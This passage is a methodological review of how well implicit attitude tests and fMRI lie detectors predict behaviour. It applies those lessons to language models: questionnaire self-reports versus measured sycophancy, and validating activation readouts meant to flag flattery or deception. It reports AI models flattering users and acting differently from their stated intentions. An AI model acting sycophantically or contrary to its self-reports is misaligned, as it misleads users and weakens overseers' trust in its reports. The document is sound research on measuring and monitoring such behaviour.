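Oswald's team also point out plain mistakes in the 2009 meta-analysis, such as a study of Germans meeting Turkish people that was filed under Black–White relations. Greenwald and his co-authors reply that correcting all the alleged errors would change the averages little. The 2009 figure is the better guide to how well the IAT predicts behaviour that a good theory links to it, but the lower figure is safer for behaviour nobody has studied yet.

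*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) covers 36,071 participants in 217 reports. Each kind of measure predicted behaviour when the other was held constant, with a standardized coefficient of 0.14 for indirect measures and 0.11 for self-reports. The correlations differed so much between studies that an average describes few of them. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) gives a 90% prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.32, the range where we would expect a new study's correlation to fall.

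Some of this variation comes from study design. Kurdi and his co-authors picked out 13 studies that set out to test the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT with clearly opposed words, compared behaviour towards two groups, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. The average correlation in these studies was 0.37, compared with 0.02 in 6 studies that scored low on the same features. The difference is encouraging for anyone designing a new study, but it rests on only 19 studies. Researchers who set out to find a link may also be more likely to publish when they find one.

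Small samples are another reason for the scatter. By Kurdi's count, the 2009 data on intergroup discrimination came from 3,471 people in 62 reports, or about 56 people per report. The standard error of a correlation in a sample of 56 is about 0.14. If the true correlation is 0.15, one study of that size could easily find a correlation of zero and the next 0.30. A researcher needs about 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15.

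### A hundred thousand people and 250 outcomes

In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures of Bias and Prejudice*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) assigned 120,882 volunteers on the Project Implicit website to one of ten topics, such as race, age or weight, and to one of four indirect tests: the standard IAT, evaluative priming, a related sorting task or the single-category IAT. The single-category version shows only one group, for example Black faces, which share a key with good words in some blocks and bad words in others. Each session also included a short self-report of the attitude and 25 outcomes, for a total of 250 across the ten topics.

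The single-category IAT was clearly the best of the four at predicting behaviour, both on its own and when added to self-reports. Axt, Buttrick and Feng think this is because it measures only reactions to the stigmatized group. A standard IAT is also affected by reactions to the other group, which seem to have weakened its predictions. This fits the near-zero correlations for behaviour towards White people.

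However, the outcomes were all self-reports of which policies people supported, how much contact they had had with a group and how they expected to feel when meeting its members. The researchers had also replaced 17 outcomes from an earlier study because these had not reliably correlated with an IAT. If anything, this should have favoured the standard IAT over the other tests, so the ranking is fairly convincing. But the study cannot show how strongly any of the tests predicts what people do.

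### An experiment run by both sides

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026), an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree run a study together. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had co-written the critical meta-analysis of 2013, and Michelangelo Vianello, who had argued against Schimmack that implicit attitudes are separate from explicit ones.

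The study included 2,114 White Americans and used four indirect tests, four self-report scales and four behavioural tasks, all concerning Black and White people. The indirect tests were the standard IAT, the single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure. One of the behaviours was trusting a partner with money.

The raw correlations with the four tasks were small. The blog Replication Index reproduces them as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11 for the standard race IAT, and 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12 for the affect misattribution procedure. Even the largest corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in a task. The standard IAT did slightly worse on average than the affect misattribution procedure, which the blog offers as further evidence that the two versions of the IAT agree so well partly because they are similar tasks.

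Axt and his collaborators then used a structural equation model to correct for measurement error. The indirect measures predicted discrimination modestly, explaining about 2.5% of the variance beyond what self-reports explained. Self-reports explained about 45%. The main results held in a multiverse analysis, which repeats the calculation under many reasonable choices of method.

The 45% that self-reports explain is variation in a latent variable, the tendency to discriminate behind all four tasks. The tasks were unreliable, so self-reports explain less of the variation in any one of them. Suppose one task correlates with the tendency at 0.40. The tendency then accounts for 16% of the variation in that task. Self-reports explain about 7% of the task's variation through the tendency (45% of 16%), and the indirect measures add 0.4%. Someone predicting how a particular participant will play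 a particular game should expect figures closer to these.

The gap between 2.5% and 45% is still very large, and it reverses the 2009 result for race, where the IAT did better than self-reports. This may be because Axt and his collaborators combined four self-report scales and removed the error from them. Another possible reason is that participants could control their behaviour in the laboratory much as they controlled their questionnaire answers. Someone who wants to seem fair can give fair answers and then make fair choices, which would raise the correlation between the two. Axt and his collaborators agree that the next step is to study organizations where people are held accountable for their decisions.

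One finding supports the older theory that automatic reactions affect behaviour unless people stop them. There was some evidence that indirect measures predicted behaviour better among people with lower executive function (roughly, the ability to direct attention and hold back impulses) and among people less motivated to control prejudice, who should be less likely to stop such reactions. Kurdi's meta-analysis is evidence against the theory, because the IAT predicted hard-to-control behaviours no better than easy-to-control ones.

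### Why a unique contribution need not mean a second attitude

Even if the extra 2.5% is real, it doesn't show that indirect tests detect a second, implicit attitude that questionnaires miss. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, Feraco (2025) uses a simulation to show why.

Feraco simulated 1,000 people, each with a single attitude that partly determined their behaviour. He gave each person an "explicit" score, which was 0.8 times the attitude plus random noise, and an "implicit" score, which was 0.5 times the attitude plus separate noise. Neither score was related to behaviour except through the attitude. When he used both to predict behaviour in a regression, the coefficients were 0.19 and 0.10, and both were statistically significant. Because each score measures the same attitude with separate noise, the two together predict behaviour better than either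 one alone.

Axt and his collaborators corrected for measurement error because they had anticipated part of this problem. If random noise were the only source of error in the scores, the correction would make the explicit and implicit factors identical, and neither could add to the other's predictions. But the correction removes only what differs between tests of the same kind, so it would leave any method variance they share, such as task-switching skill in the two IATs or a wish to look good in the self-reports.

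For example, suppose self-report and indirect measures both reflect a single attitude, which correlates at 0.40 with behaviour. Suppose also that, after correction for measurement error, the self-report factor and the indirect factor each load 0.707 on that attitude. The attitude then accounts for half the variance of each factor, and the other half is unrelated to behaviour.

- Each factor correlates with behaviour at 0.707 × 0.40 = 0.283, and so explains 8.0% of its variance alone.
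- The two factors correlate with each other at 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.50.
- The variance that the second factor adds is (0.283 − 0.50 × 0.283)² ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.020 ÷ 0.75, or 2.7%.

Together the factors explain 10.7%. A perfect measure of the attitude would explain 16%, so a third measure of the same attitude could still add more. The 2.7% is about what Axt and his collaborators found, but this example contains only one attitude.

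A single attitude could also produce the results of the actual study. In Schimmack's analysis of the same data, the indirect and self-report factors correlated at about 0.8. Suppose the self-report factor loads 0.92 on one attitude, the indirect factor loads 0.87, and the attitude correlates at 0.73 with the tendency to discriminate. The factors would then correlate at 0.80, self-reports would explain 45% of the variation in that tendency, and indirect measures would add 2.5%. The extra 2.5% is therefore not evidence against the single-attitude account. The fit doesn't support the account either, because three adjustable numbers can usually reproduce three results.

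Feraco also reanalysed the data with a general attitude added above the explicit and implicit factors. The implicit factor's own contribution fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.23). This part of his argument is much weaker than the simulation because, above the level of the individual tests, his model has eight quantities to estimate from only six variances and covariances. The 0.09 therefore comes from one of infinitely many sets of coefficients that would fit the data equally well.

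Comparing different kinds of behaviour is a better way to tell whether the two measures reflect one attitude or two. If both measures predict behaviour only through a single attitude, then anything that makes that attitude a better predictor should strengthen both correlations in the same proportion. In Kurdi's meta-analysis, the correlations for self-reports changed with how controllable the behaviour was, while those for the IAT did not, which counts against the simplest single-attitude account. However, a wish to look good could affect both questionnaire answers and deliberate behaviour, and so produce the same pattern without any implicit attitude.

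### Do small effects matter when they repeat?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accept that the correlations are small but argue that they still matter, because small biases can affect many people or the same person many times. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of passing each of a series of hurdles, and members of another group have a 98% chance. At a single hurdle, the difference is trivial and corresponds to a correlation of 0.04. But 78% of the first group would pass all of 25 hurdles (0.99²⁵), compared with 60% of the second (0.98²⁵).

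They also compare the correlations with a legal standard. Under the "four-fifths rule", US courts can treat it as a sign of discrimination if one group gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as another. If the groups are the same size and half of all people get the outcome, the 80% threshold corresponds to a correlation of only 0.11 between group and outcome. Swedish field experiments found correlations of 0.11 and 0.18 between applicants' ethnicity and their treatment by employers, and both disadvantages were large enough to break the rule.

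They calculated that if every police officer in New York scored one standard deviation below the average on a race IAT instead of one above, the Black–White difference in stops would fall by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops. This assumes the correlation of 0.148 from Oswald's meta-analysis.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Using the IAT to predict ethnic and racial discrimination*, reply that these thought experiments "depend crucially on untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police calculation, for example, uses differences between 76 precincts to estimate how much stops vary, but the precincts differ in crime, population and policing policy as well as in their officers. It also assumes that lowering officers' scores would change whom they stop, which a correlation cannot establish.

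The other two calculations are about a different correlation. A correlation of 0.11 between ethnicity and being hired measures how much discrimination there is, whereas a correlation of 0.11 between IAT scores and managers' decisions measures how well the test identifies the managers who discriminate. If every manager discriminated equally, the first correlation could be large but the second would be zero. Small amounts of discrimination should be taken seriously because they add up over repeated decisions, but this doesn't show that the IAT measures their source.

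Greenwald and his co-authors also mention a trial in which aspirin prevented many heart attacks, although its effect was a correlation of only 0.035. Doctors could act on that result because the researchers had assigned the aspirin at random. Participants in the IAT studies were not randomly assigned their attitudes, so the correlations alone can't show that those attitudes caused their behaviour.

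Both sides agree that the IAT should not be used to identify individuals likely to discriminate. Greenwald and his co-authors think it is better suited to detecting bias across a large organization.

### Specific measures predict specific acts

The IAT's weak record may be partly due to a mismatch between what it measures and the behaviours researchers have used it to predict. In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein set out the correspondence principle, which holds that a measure predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific. For example, asking whether someone cares about the environment is a poor guide to whether they will take the bus on Tuesday, but asking about that bus trip should work better.

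Kurdi, Carroll and Banaji used an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about hair texture and asked participants about a legal case in which a Black employee had suffered discrimination because of her hair. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) recount in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that attitudes to hair texture predicted responses to the case better than general attitudes to Black people did. In contrast, the 2019 meta-analysis includes a study in which the attitude and the behaviour were much less closely related, with implicit racial attitudes compared to tobacco use.

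Broad measures can predict broad patterns of behaviour well even when they predict each act badly. Suppose a trait correlates at only 0.20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate at 0.10 with one another. The trait's correlation with the total across all 20 is (20 × 0.20) ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.10), or 0.53, so researchers who recorded only one act would underestimate how much the trait matters.

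The IAT has other problems besides a mismatch in specificity. Meissner and her co-authors list several, and estimate that indirect measures explain between 1% and 5% of the variance in behaviour beyond what self-reports explain. People may like something without wanting it, as when someone who loves cake has just eaten three slices, and wanting often predicts behaviour better. People taking the test may also simplify it. In the easy blocks of the flower–insect IAT, they can ignore the categories and press one key for everything pleasant and the other for everything unpleasant. People differ in how much they do this, for reasons that may have nothing to do with their attitudes.

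Morehouse and her co-authors apply the correspondence principle to tests of bias in language models. In one study they describe, models consistently paired "surgeon" with men's names and "nurse" with women's names. In another, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of similar quality. Both results can be right despite seeming to conflict, because the tasks differ and a model may be biased in one but not the other. The researchers recommend choosing a test that resembles the intended use, so someone worried about hiring should test how the model handles job applications.

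Morehouse and her co-authors cite studies in which bias in models' embeddings, the vectors that represent words or sentences, did not correlate with bias in the tasks the models later performed. They restrict their framework to what models write, partly because it is hard to predict how a pattern in the vectors will affect the text. Bias read from a later layer's activations might predict behaviour better, but anyone using this method would need to show that it does.

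### What language models report and what they do

The correspondence principle may also explain why language models' answers to personality questionnaires have predicted their behaviour poorly. Pengrui Han and colleagues reported in 2025 that models answered such questionnaires coherently, but that their answers did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. A link was hard to find because the questionnaire measured the Big Five traits, which are deliberately general, and because the models filled it in and did the tasks in separate conversations.

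*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) changed both features to see which mattered. As an alternative to the Big Five, it used questions based on Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's intention to do it, their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five question might ask whether the model is cautious in general, while the corresponding planned-behaviour question asks whether it intends to "flip cards carefully" in a particular card game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

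They tested 11 models on four tasks. The card game measured risk-taking, and a task modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments measured sycophancy. An honesty task tested whether the model's stated confidence was well calibrated, and a word-association task modelled on the IAT measured stereotypes. For each model they varied the system prompt, the random seed and the temperature (how randomly it chooses each word), which gave about 54 pairs of self-reports and behaviour per task. The correlations are therefore within each model, not between models. In the card game, for example, they measure whether a model plays more cautiously under the settings where it describes itself as more cautious.

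When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the behaviour-specific self-reports had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across the risk, sycophancy and honesty tasks. The best Big Five traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, only three were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and two of those three were in the wrong direction.

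Separating the conversations changed some results much more than others. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the same model's behaviour in the two kinds of session.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two kinds of session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
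| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Word association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models' self-reports were fairly consistent between sessions (0.59), but their behaviour was not consistent at all. Qwen 235B's behaviour in one kind of session had a correlation of −0.96 with its behaviour in the other, so the settings that made it most sycophantic in one made it least sycophantic in the other. Kocielnik and his co-authors conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. A model that has just endorsed a way of acting tends to act that way while its answer is still in the conversation. A developer who relied on the 0.47 correlation would be measuring an effect of their own test.

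For honesty, most of the correlation between self-report and behaviour remained, which suggests that something more lasting affects both. But these results are averages, and the models differed widely. With all the tasks combined, only 2 of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation clearly above zero in separate conversations. Giving the models a detailed character to play made their self-reports more consistent but did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine.

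On the word-association task, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and his co-authors say their theory predicts this, and compare it to people who show a bias more when they try hard to suppress it. That explanation is doubtful for a model pairing words. The result is very stable, though, and a developer could in principle use a reliable negative correlation for prediction just as well as a positive one.

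Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models with one another. Each model did a word-sorting task, answered a questionnaire about altruism, and made 17 choices, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it. The choices correlated at 0.22 with the word-sorting scores (95% interval −0.19 to 0.57) and at 0.36 with the questionnaire scores (−0.04 to 0.66). Neither correlation was statistically significant, and with only 24 models the study can't establish whether either measure predicts altruism or which predicts it better. In an earlier pilot with eight models, the word-sorting scores correlated with the choices at −0.63.

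Andric calls the word-sorting task an IAT but acknowledges that it measures explicit associations between meanings, because it doesn't record response times. Models labelled words such as "generous" and "greedy" as self-interested or other-interested, which is close to a vocabulary test. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 out of 1, so there was little variation in scores from which to predict behaviour.

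He also reports that the models claimed to be 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because the first is an average rating on a seven-point scale converted to run from 0 to 100, and the second is the share of choices that benefited someone else. If he had raised the amount to donate from $100 to $10,000, the second figure would probably have fallen, widening the gap even though the models rated themselves the same. The choices were also advice to an imaginary friend, so a model gave up nothing by choosing the donation.

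### The test an activation readout should pass

A readout that correlates with behaviour may add nothing to what can already be learned from the model's text. Suppose researchers give a model one of three system prompts, which discourage, permit or encourage flattery. They take a readout before each response, and a judge rates the response for flattery from 0 to 100. The average readouts under the three prompts are −1, 0 and 1, and the average ratings are 20, 50 and 80. Within each prompt, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the readouts and 15 for the ratings, and the two are unrelated.

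Across all the responses, the readout and the ratings correlate at 0.73, but the system prompt alone predicts the ratings just as well, and the readout adds nothing once we know the prompt. A researcher who published only the overall correlation could make it look like strong evidence that the readout predicts flattery, so researchers should also report the correlation within each prompt. The within-prompt correlation matters most to developers, because their users mostly share one system prompt and they want to know which conversations will go wrong.

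A fair test would compare the readout with the cheaper information a developer already has. For sycophancy, it could work like this:

1. Choose an outcome that doesn't depend on the readout, such as whether the model agrees with a user who is wrong.
2. Predict the outcome from the model's answers to specific questions about sycophancy and from all the text visible before the response, using a good text classifier or another language model.
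3. Add the readout, taken before the response begins, and measure how much the predictions improve on conversations that played no part in building either predictor.

The formula from the example about one attitude can be used to estimate how much the readout would add to the questionnaire and the text. Suppose the questionnaire and the text together correlate at 0.60 with sycophancy, and the readout correlates with it at 0.50. Alone, the readout explains 25% of the variance in sycophancy. If it correlates at 0.70 with the prediction from the questionnaire and the text, it adds only (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60)² ÷ (1 − 0.70²), or 1.3%. If it correlates with that prediction at 0.30, it adds 11%. We therefore can't judge whether the readout is worth having from its correlation with behaviour alone.

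The comparison is only fair if the first predictor is good. A weak text classifier will miss things that a careful reader would notice, and the readout will then seem to add information that was already in the text. The questionnaire should also be as specific as the outcome. Beating a Big Five questionnaire would show little, because it performed so poorly in Kocielnik's experiments.

A developer who wants a warning of flattery during a conversation should take the readout from that conversation, since the context helps cause the flattery. To support a claim that the model is sycophantic in general, the developer should take the readout and measure the behaviour in separate conversations on different topics, averaging the behaviour over many of them.

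Feraco's objection applies here too. If a readout and a text classifier are both imperfect measures of the same tendency to flatter, the two together will predict flattery better than either alone. A developer can benefit from an extra 2.7% without knowing where it comes from, particularly if missing a few cases would be harmful. But the improvement would not show that the activations contain a trait that can't be detected in the text.

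## Brain-scan lie detection and the problem of confounds

Researchers have tried to detect lies from brain scans, which is the closest human precedent for reading deception from a language model's activations. In the laboratory, some classifiers separated lies from truths with more than 90% accuracy. But in most of these experiments, the lies also differed from the truths in other ways. For example, people usually lied about an item they had reason to remember. Such a difference is called a confound, and the classifier may be detecting it instead of the lie.

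### From arousal to the brain

A polygraph records sweating, breathing and heart rate while an examiner asks questions. These are signs of arousal, which innocent people can also feel when a police officer asks whether they broke into a jewellery shop. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, writes that no bodily response is unique to deception, and that honest suspects may react to such questions as strongly as liars do.

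Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) seemed to offer a way round this. Active neurons need oxygen, and the scanner detects small changes in the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood across the brain. Researchers reasoned that a liar has to hold back the truth, so regions involved in self-control should work harder during a lie. The scan would then measure part of the act of deceiving, whereas the polygraph measures only how nervous the person is. An fMRI test would therefore detect a calm liar without flagging a nervous person who was telling the truth.

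Early results were encouraging. *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection* (Langleben, Hakun and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which machine-learning classifiers identified deception in individual people with over 90% accuracy, and notes that this compares well with the usual estimates for the polygraph.

### How to get people to lie in a scanner

In an instructed-lie experiment, the researcher tells participants when to lie. Andrew Kozel and colleagues had people choose a ring or a watch from a drawer, hide it in a locker and then deny having taken either. Someone who took the ring was lying about the ring and telling the truth about the watch. The researchers subtracted brain activity during the true denials from activity during the false ones and treated the difference as a sign of lying. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (Wagner, Bonnie and colleagues, 2016) gives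 accuracies of 71% to 90% for three experiments of this kind.

The concealed information test comes from polygraph research and originally had a different purpose. The examiner asks a multiple-choice question about the crime, such as whether the thief took a gold watch, a diamond ring or a pearl necklace. The correct answer should stand out only to someone who knows it. With six questions of five options each, the probability that an innocent person responds most strongly to the correct option every time is 1 in 5⁶, or 1 in 15,625.

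Ben-Shakhar considers this the only polygraph method with a proper scientific basis, but stresses that it detects knowledge. A witness or anyone who had read about the theft in a newspaper would also recognize the ring. The police need further evidence to infer guilt or deception.

Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues (2002), in *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception*, ran this test in a brain scanner under its older name, the Guilty Knowledge Test. They gave people two playing cards and told them to acknowledge one and deny having the other. This added instructed lying to a test of knowledge, so any extra response to the denied card could come from the lie or from the recognition that the original test was designed to detect.

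Critics also doubt whether following an instruction to lie counts as lying, since the person is cooperating with the experimenter and deceiving nobody.

### Which regions respond

In 2014, Martha Farah and colleagues combined 28 comparisons of lying with truth-telling from 23 fMRI studies. They tested whether the coordinates of peak activity from these studies clustered more closely than they would by chance. According to Wagner and colleagues, the 321 peaks clustered in parts of the prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal lobe and the anterior insula, but no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

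Meier, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, did a similar meta-analysis of 45 studies and found seven clusters in broadly similar places. More than half of the studies used instructed lies. Meier and colleagues concluded that the supramarginal gyrus, part of the inferior parietal lobe, was a key component of deception.

This is fairly good evidence that the experiments have something in common, but it could be something other than lying. If most of the studies share a confound, combining them will make its effect clearer. Meier and colleagues also describe an earlier meta-analysis by Shawn Christ and colleagues, in which 10 of the 13 main regions were ones that people also use for working memory, suppressing a response or switching between tasks.

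Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton used a cover story to study lies that people chose to tell without being instructed to. They told participants that the study tested whether anyone can predict coin flips, and paid them for correct predictions. On some trials, participants kept their prediction to themselves and reported afterwards whether they had been right. The researchers identified the likely cheats by their improbably high success rates. As Wagner and colleagues recount, the cheats had more prefrontal activity when they decided to lie, but even more when they could have lied and instead reported a loss. A lie detector based on that activity would have rated these honest reports as more deceptive than the lies.

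### The same regions when nobody lies

The most direct way to test for a confound is to remove the lie and keep everything else the same. Hakun, Seelig and colleagues did this in *fMRI investigation of the cognitive structure of the Concealed Information Test* (2008) with three women. Each secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and put it in her pocket. In the scanner, they saw each number from 1 to 9 five times with the question "Do you have the number?" and had to deny having the one in their pocket. The correct button was therefore always "no", which ruled out any difference in the movement itself.

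Each woman then saw the same numbers in two other tasks. In one, she had to decide whether each number was greater than 10, and in the other she only looked at them.

When the women lied, the secret number produced more activity than the other numbers in much the same frontal and parietal regions as in 40 earlier participants. The pattern was nearly identical when they only looked at the numbers. With the question about 10, only the left inferior frontal gyrus responded more to the secret number in all three women, though one of them still showed the whole pattern.

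Three people is a very small sample. The lying task also always came first, and the women had practised it before entering the scanner, so they may still have been thinking about the lie while they looked at the numbers. Hakun and colleagues reply that the question about 10 also came after the lying task, and that the pattern mostly disappeared in two of the three women. This only partly answers the objection, because that question gave the women something else to think about, which they didn't have when they were just looking at the numbers.

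An experiment without lies avoids the practice problem. In *fMRI-activation patterns in the detection of concealed information rely on memory-related effects*, Gamer, Klimecki and colleagues (2012) had people memorize certain banknotes and playing cards. The participants then saw these items mixed with eight others and pressed the same button to acknowledge each one. The memorized items produced more activity than the others in the inferior frontal regions on both sides, the right supramarginal gyrus and the supplementary motor area.

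Gamer and colleagues attribute the difference to memory retrieval. Researchers had associated several of these regions with lying, including the supramarginal gyrus, which Meier and her co-authors later singled out. Kozel's ring-and-watch study has the same problem, because people have a stronger memory of an object they took from a drawer and hid than of one they left behind.

These experiments show that recognizing an important item is enough to produce much of the pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a lie. Lying may still have an effect of its own on the brain.

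### Reverse inference

In these experiments, researchers start with a mental process, such as lying, and measure the brain activity that goes with it. Lie detection has to infer the process from the activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Most people with measles have a rash, but a rash is weak evidence of measles because it has many other causes. In the same way, a pattern of brain activity can be likely when someone lies, and lying can still be unlikely when the pattern appears.

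Bayes' rule gives the relation between them:

probability of a lie, given the activity = (share of lies with the activity × share of statements that are lies) ÷ (share of all statements with the activity)

Suppose a scan correctly identifies 80% of liars (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20% of truthful people (its false-positive rate). If an employer scans 1,000 staff and 5% of them are lying, the results will be as follows:

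| | Flagged as lying | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truthful people | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 people flagged, 40 are lying, so a positive result is right 17% of the time. The scan is "80% accurate" because it classifies 800 of the 1,000 people correctly, but an employer who assumed that everyone was honest would classify 950 correctly.

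In a typical experiment, about half the statements are lies, and a positive result from the same scan would be right 80% of the time. Laboratory accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a positive result where lies are rare.

Confounds make this worse because the false-positive rate depends on which truthful people the researchers tested. The 20% rate might come from people who had never seen the stolen ring. If the staff all handled the ring at work, the scan might flag 70% of the truthful ones because they recognize it. It would then flag 665 honest people along with the 40 liars, and only 6% of its positive results would be correct, hardly better than picking people at random.

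In a mock-crime experiment that Kozel and colleagues published in 2009, brain scans flagged every participant who had committed the crime, but also 67% of those who had not. At those rates, if 5% of the people tested were lying, about 7% of positive results would be correct.

### A game with lies and a game without

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds by improving the validity of fMRI-based neural prediction*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a brain-based classifier detects deception specifically. They designed two games that differed only in whether the player could lie.

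In both games the participant, called the sender, sees two ways of dividing money with another person, called the receiver. For example, Option A gives the sender $10 and the receiver $7, and Option B reverses the amounts. The receiver chooses between the options but cannot see the amounts, and so depends on the sender's message. The researchers told senders that receivers follow the message 78% of the time.

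In the deception game, the sender says either "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the opposite, and one of these claims is false. In the control game, the sender says either "I prefer that you choose option A" or the same about B. A sender who wants the $10 can recommend A in either game, but has to lie only in the deception game.

Participants recommended the option that was better for themselves less often when doing so required a lie (54.6% of the time) than in the control game (61.9%). The analysis covers 33 of the 40 participants. The other seven almost always made the same kind of choice in at least one game, which left too little variation to predict.

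For each person, Lee and colleagues averaged the scans from deceptive choices into one image and those from honest choices into another. They trained a classifier on the images from 32 people, used it to tell which of the remaining person's two images was the deceptive one, and repeated this with each person left out in turn. The classifier was right for 78.8% of people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

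They then applied the same classifier, without retraining it, to the control game, where it had to distinguish selfish choices from generous ones. It was right for 69.7% of people, although nobody had lied. The difference between 78.8% and 69.7% was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

With 33 people, those percentages correspond to 26 and 23 correct answers. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the 9-point gap runs from about −12 to +30 points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in how well the classifier worked in the two games. It still shows that the classifier lacks discriminant validity, because a measure of deception should not predict honest selfishness at all.

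The results for single choices were much weaker. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen truth, and guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 56.6% in the deception game and 55.4% for selfish choices in the control game (p = 0.71). Averaging over many choices had removed a lot of noise, but an investigator usually wants to know about one particular answer.

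The 78.8% result also came from an easier task than real lie detection. Every participant had told some lies, whereas a suspect may have told none, and the classifier only had to identify which of two averages contained the lies.

Lee and colleagues then tested the classifier on a mixture of lies and honest but selfish choices, and it did no better than chance. They compare the classifier to a pregnancy test, which measures a hormone. The test works well for most people, but some cancers raise the same hormone, so it would do badly in a group that included many patients with those cancers.

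### Removing the shared signal

If a classifier responds to both selfishness and deception, it might be possible to remove its response to selfishness and keep its response to deception. Lee and colleagues developed a method for this called dual-goal tuning, in which the classifier has to predict deception as well as it can while performing no better than chance in the control game.

The classifier works much like a probe on a language model's activations. It gives a weight to each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, and adds up the weighted activity. Dual-goal tuning first calculates these weights in the usual way. It then calculates a second set of numbers, the covariance between each voxel's activity and selfish choices in the control game, and subtracts from the weights the part that points in the same direction:

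new weights = old weights − k × (old weights · control pattern) ÷ (control pattern · control pattern) × control pattern

The dots denote dot products. The researchers choose k, the amount to subtract, so that the classifier's predictions in the control game fall to chance for people it was not trained on.

Suppose there are only two voxels. A selfish choice raises the activity of both by 1, so the control pattern is (1, 1). Lying raises the first by a further 1. If the ordinary classifier has weights of (3, 1), a generous choice scores 0, an honest selfish choice scores 3 + 1 = 4, and a selfish lie scores 6 + 1 = 7. With a cut-off of 3.5, halfway between the generous choice and the lie, the classifier will classify the honest selfish choice as a lie.

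The dot product of the weights with the control pattern is 4, and the control pattern's dot product with itself is 2. With k = 1, the method subtracts 2 × (1, 1) from the weights, leaving (1, −1). The honest selfish choice now scores 0, the same as the generous one, and the lie scores 1. The classifier no longer responds to selfishness, but it also gives the lie a much lower score, so random noise in the scan would matter more.

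In the real data, the correlation between the classifier's scores and selfish choices in the control game fell from 0.084 to −0.007. The AUC for deception fell only slightly, from 56.6% to 56.0%. On the mixture of lies and honest selfish choices, the AUC was 53.3%, significantly better than chance (p = 0.018).

Lee and colleagues tried three simpler methods, none of which did better than chance on the mixture. One deleted the voxels that responded to selfishness. This fails when the same voxels also carry information about lying, as the first voxel does in the example. Another labeled all the choices in the control game as truthful and retrained the classifier. This gives the classifier more examples of truths but doesn't force it to score selfish truths the same as generous ones.

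They also applied dual-goal tuning separately to small areas throughout the brain. The left occipital pole, which processes vision, had been one of the best areas for predicting deception, but it lost its predictive power after this tuning. The superior frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate cortex kept some of theirs. Both appear in earlier meta-analyses of deception, so the older studies may have been partly right about where to look.

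An AUC of 53.3% means that the corrected classifier ranks a lie above an honest selfish choice about 53 times in 100. This suggests that some signal remains after removing selfishness, which is scientifically interesting, but the signal is far too weak to use on a suspect.

The remaining signal may not be specific to deception either, because the method removes only what the two games have in common. In the deception game, people also had to work out whether a message was true, and they may have worried more about how they would look. Lee and colleagues accept that either difference could explain the remaining signal. A third game, in which people check whether a message is true but have no reason to lie, could test the first possibility. In principle there is always another confound to test for, but each one that researchers rule out makes it more credible that the remaining signal reflects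 deception.

### From an experiment to one person

As with the IAT, an effect that is clear in a group average may be little help in judging an individual. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues estimated that the average retest reliability of brain activity during fMRI tasks was 0.397, lower than the IAT's 0.50. By the attenuation formula, a reliability of 0.397 would limit the correlation between measured brain activity and even a perfectly measured trait to √0.397, or 0.63.

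The figure matters most for comparisons between people, such as inferring that someone is a habitual liar from an unusually strong prefrontal response. It matters less for a lie detector that compares one person's answers to different questions in a single session. If Anna's brain responds more strongly than Ben's to everything, that difference cancels out when Anna's responses are compared only with each other. Scan noise still affects that comparison, but the accuracy figures from experiments like Lee's already include its effect.

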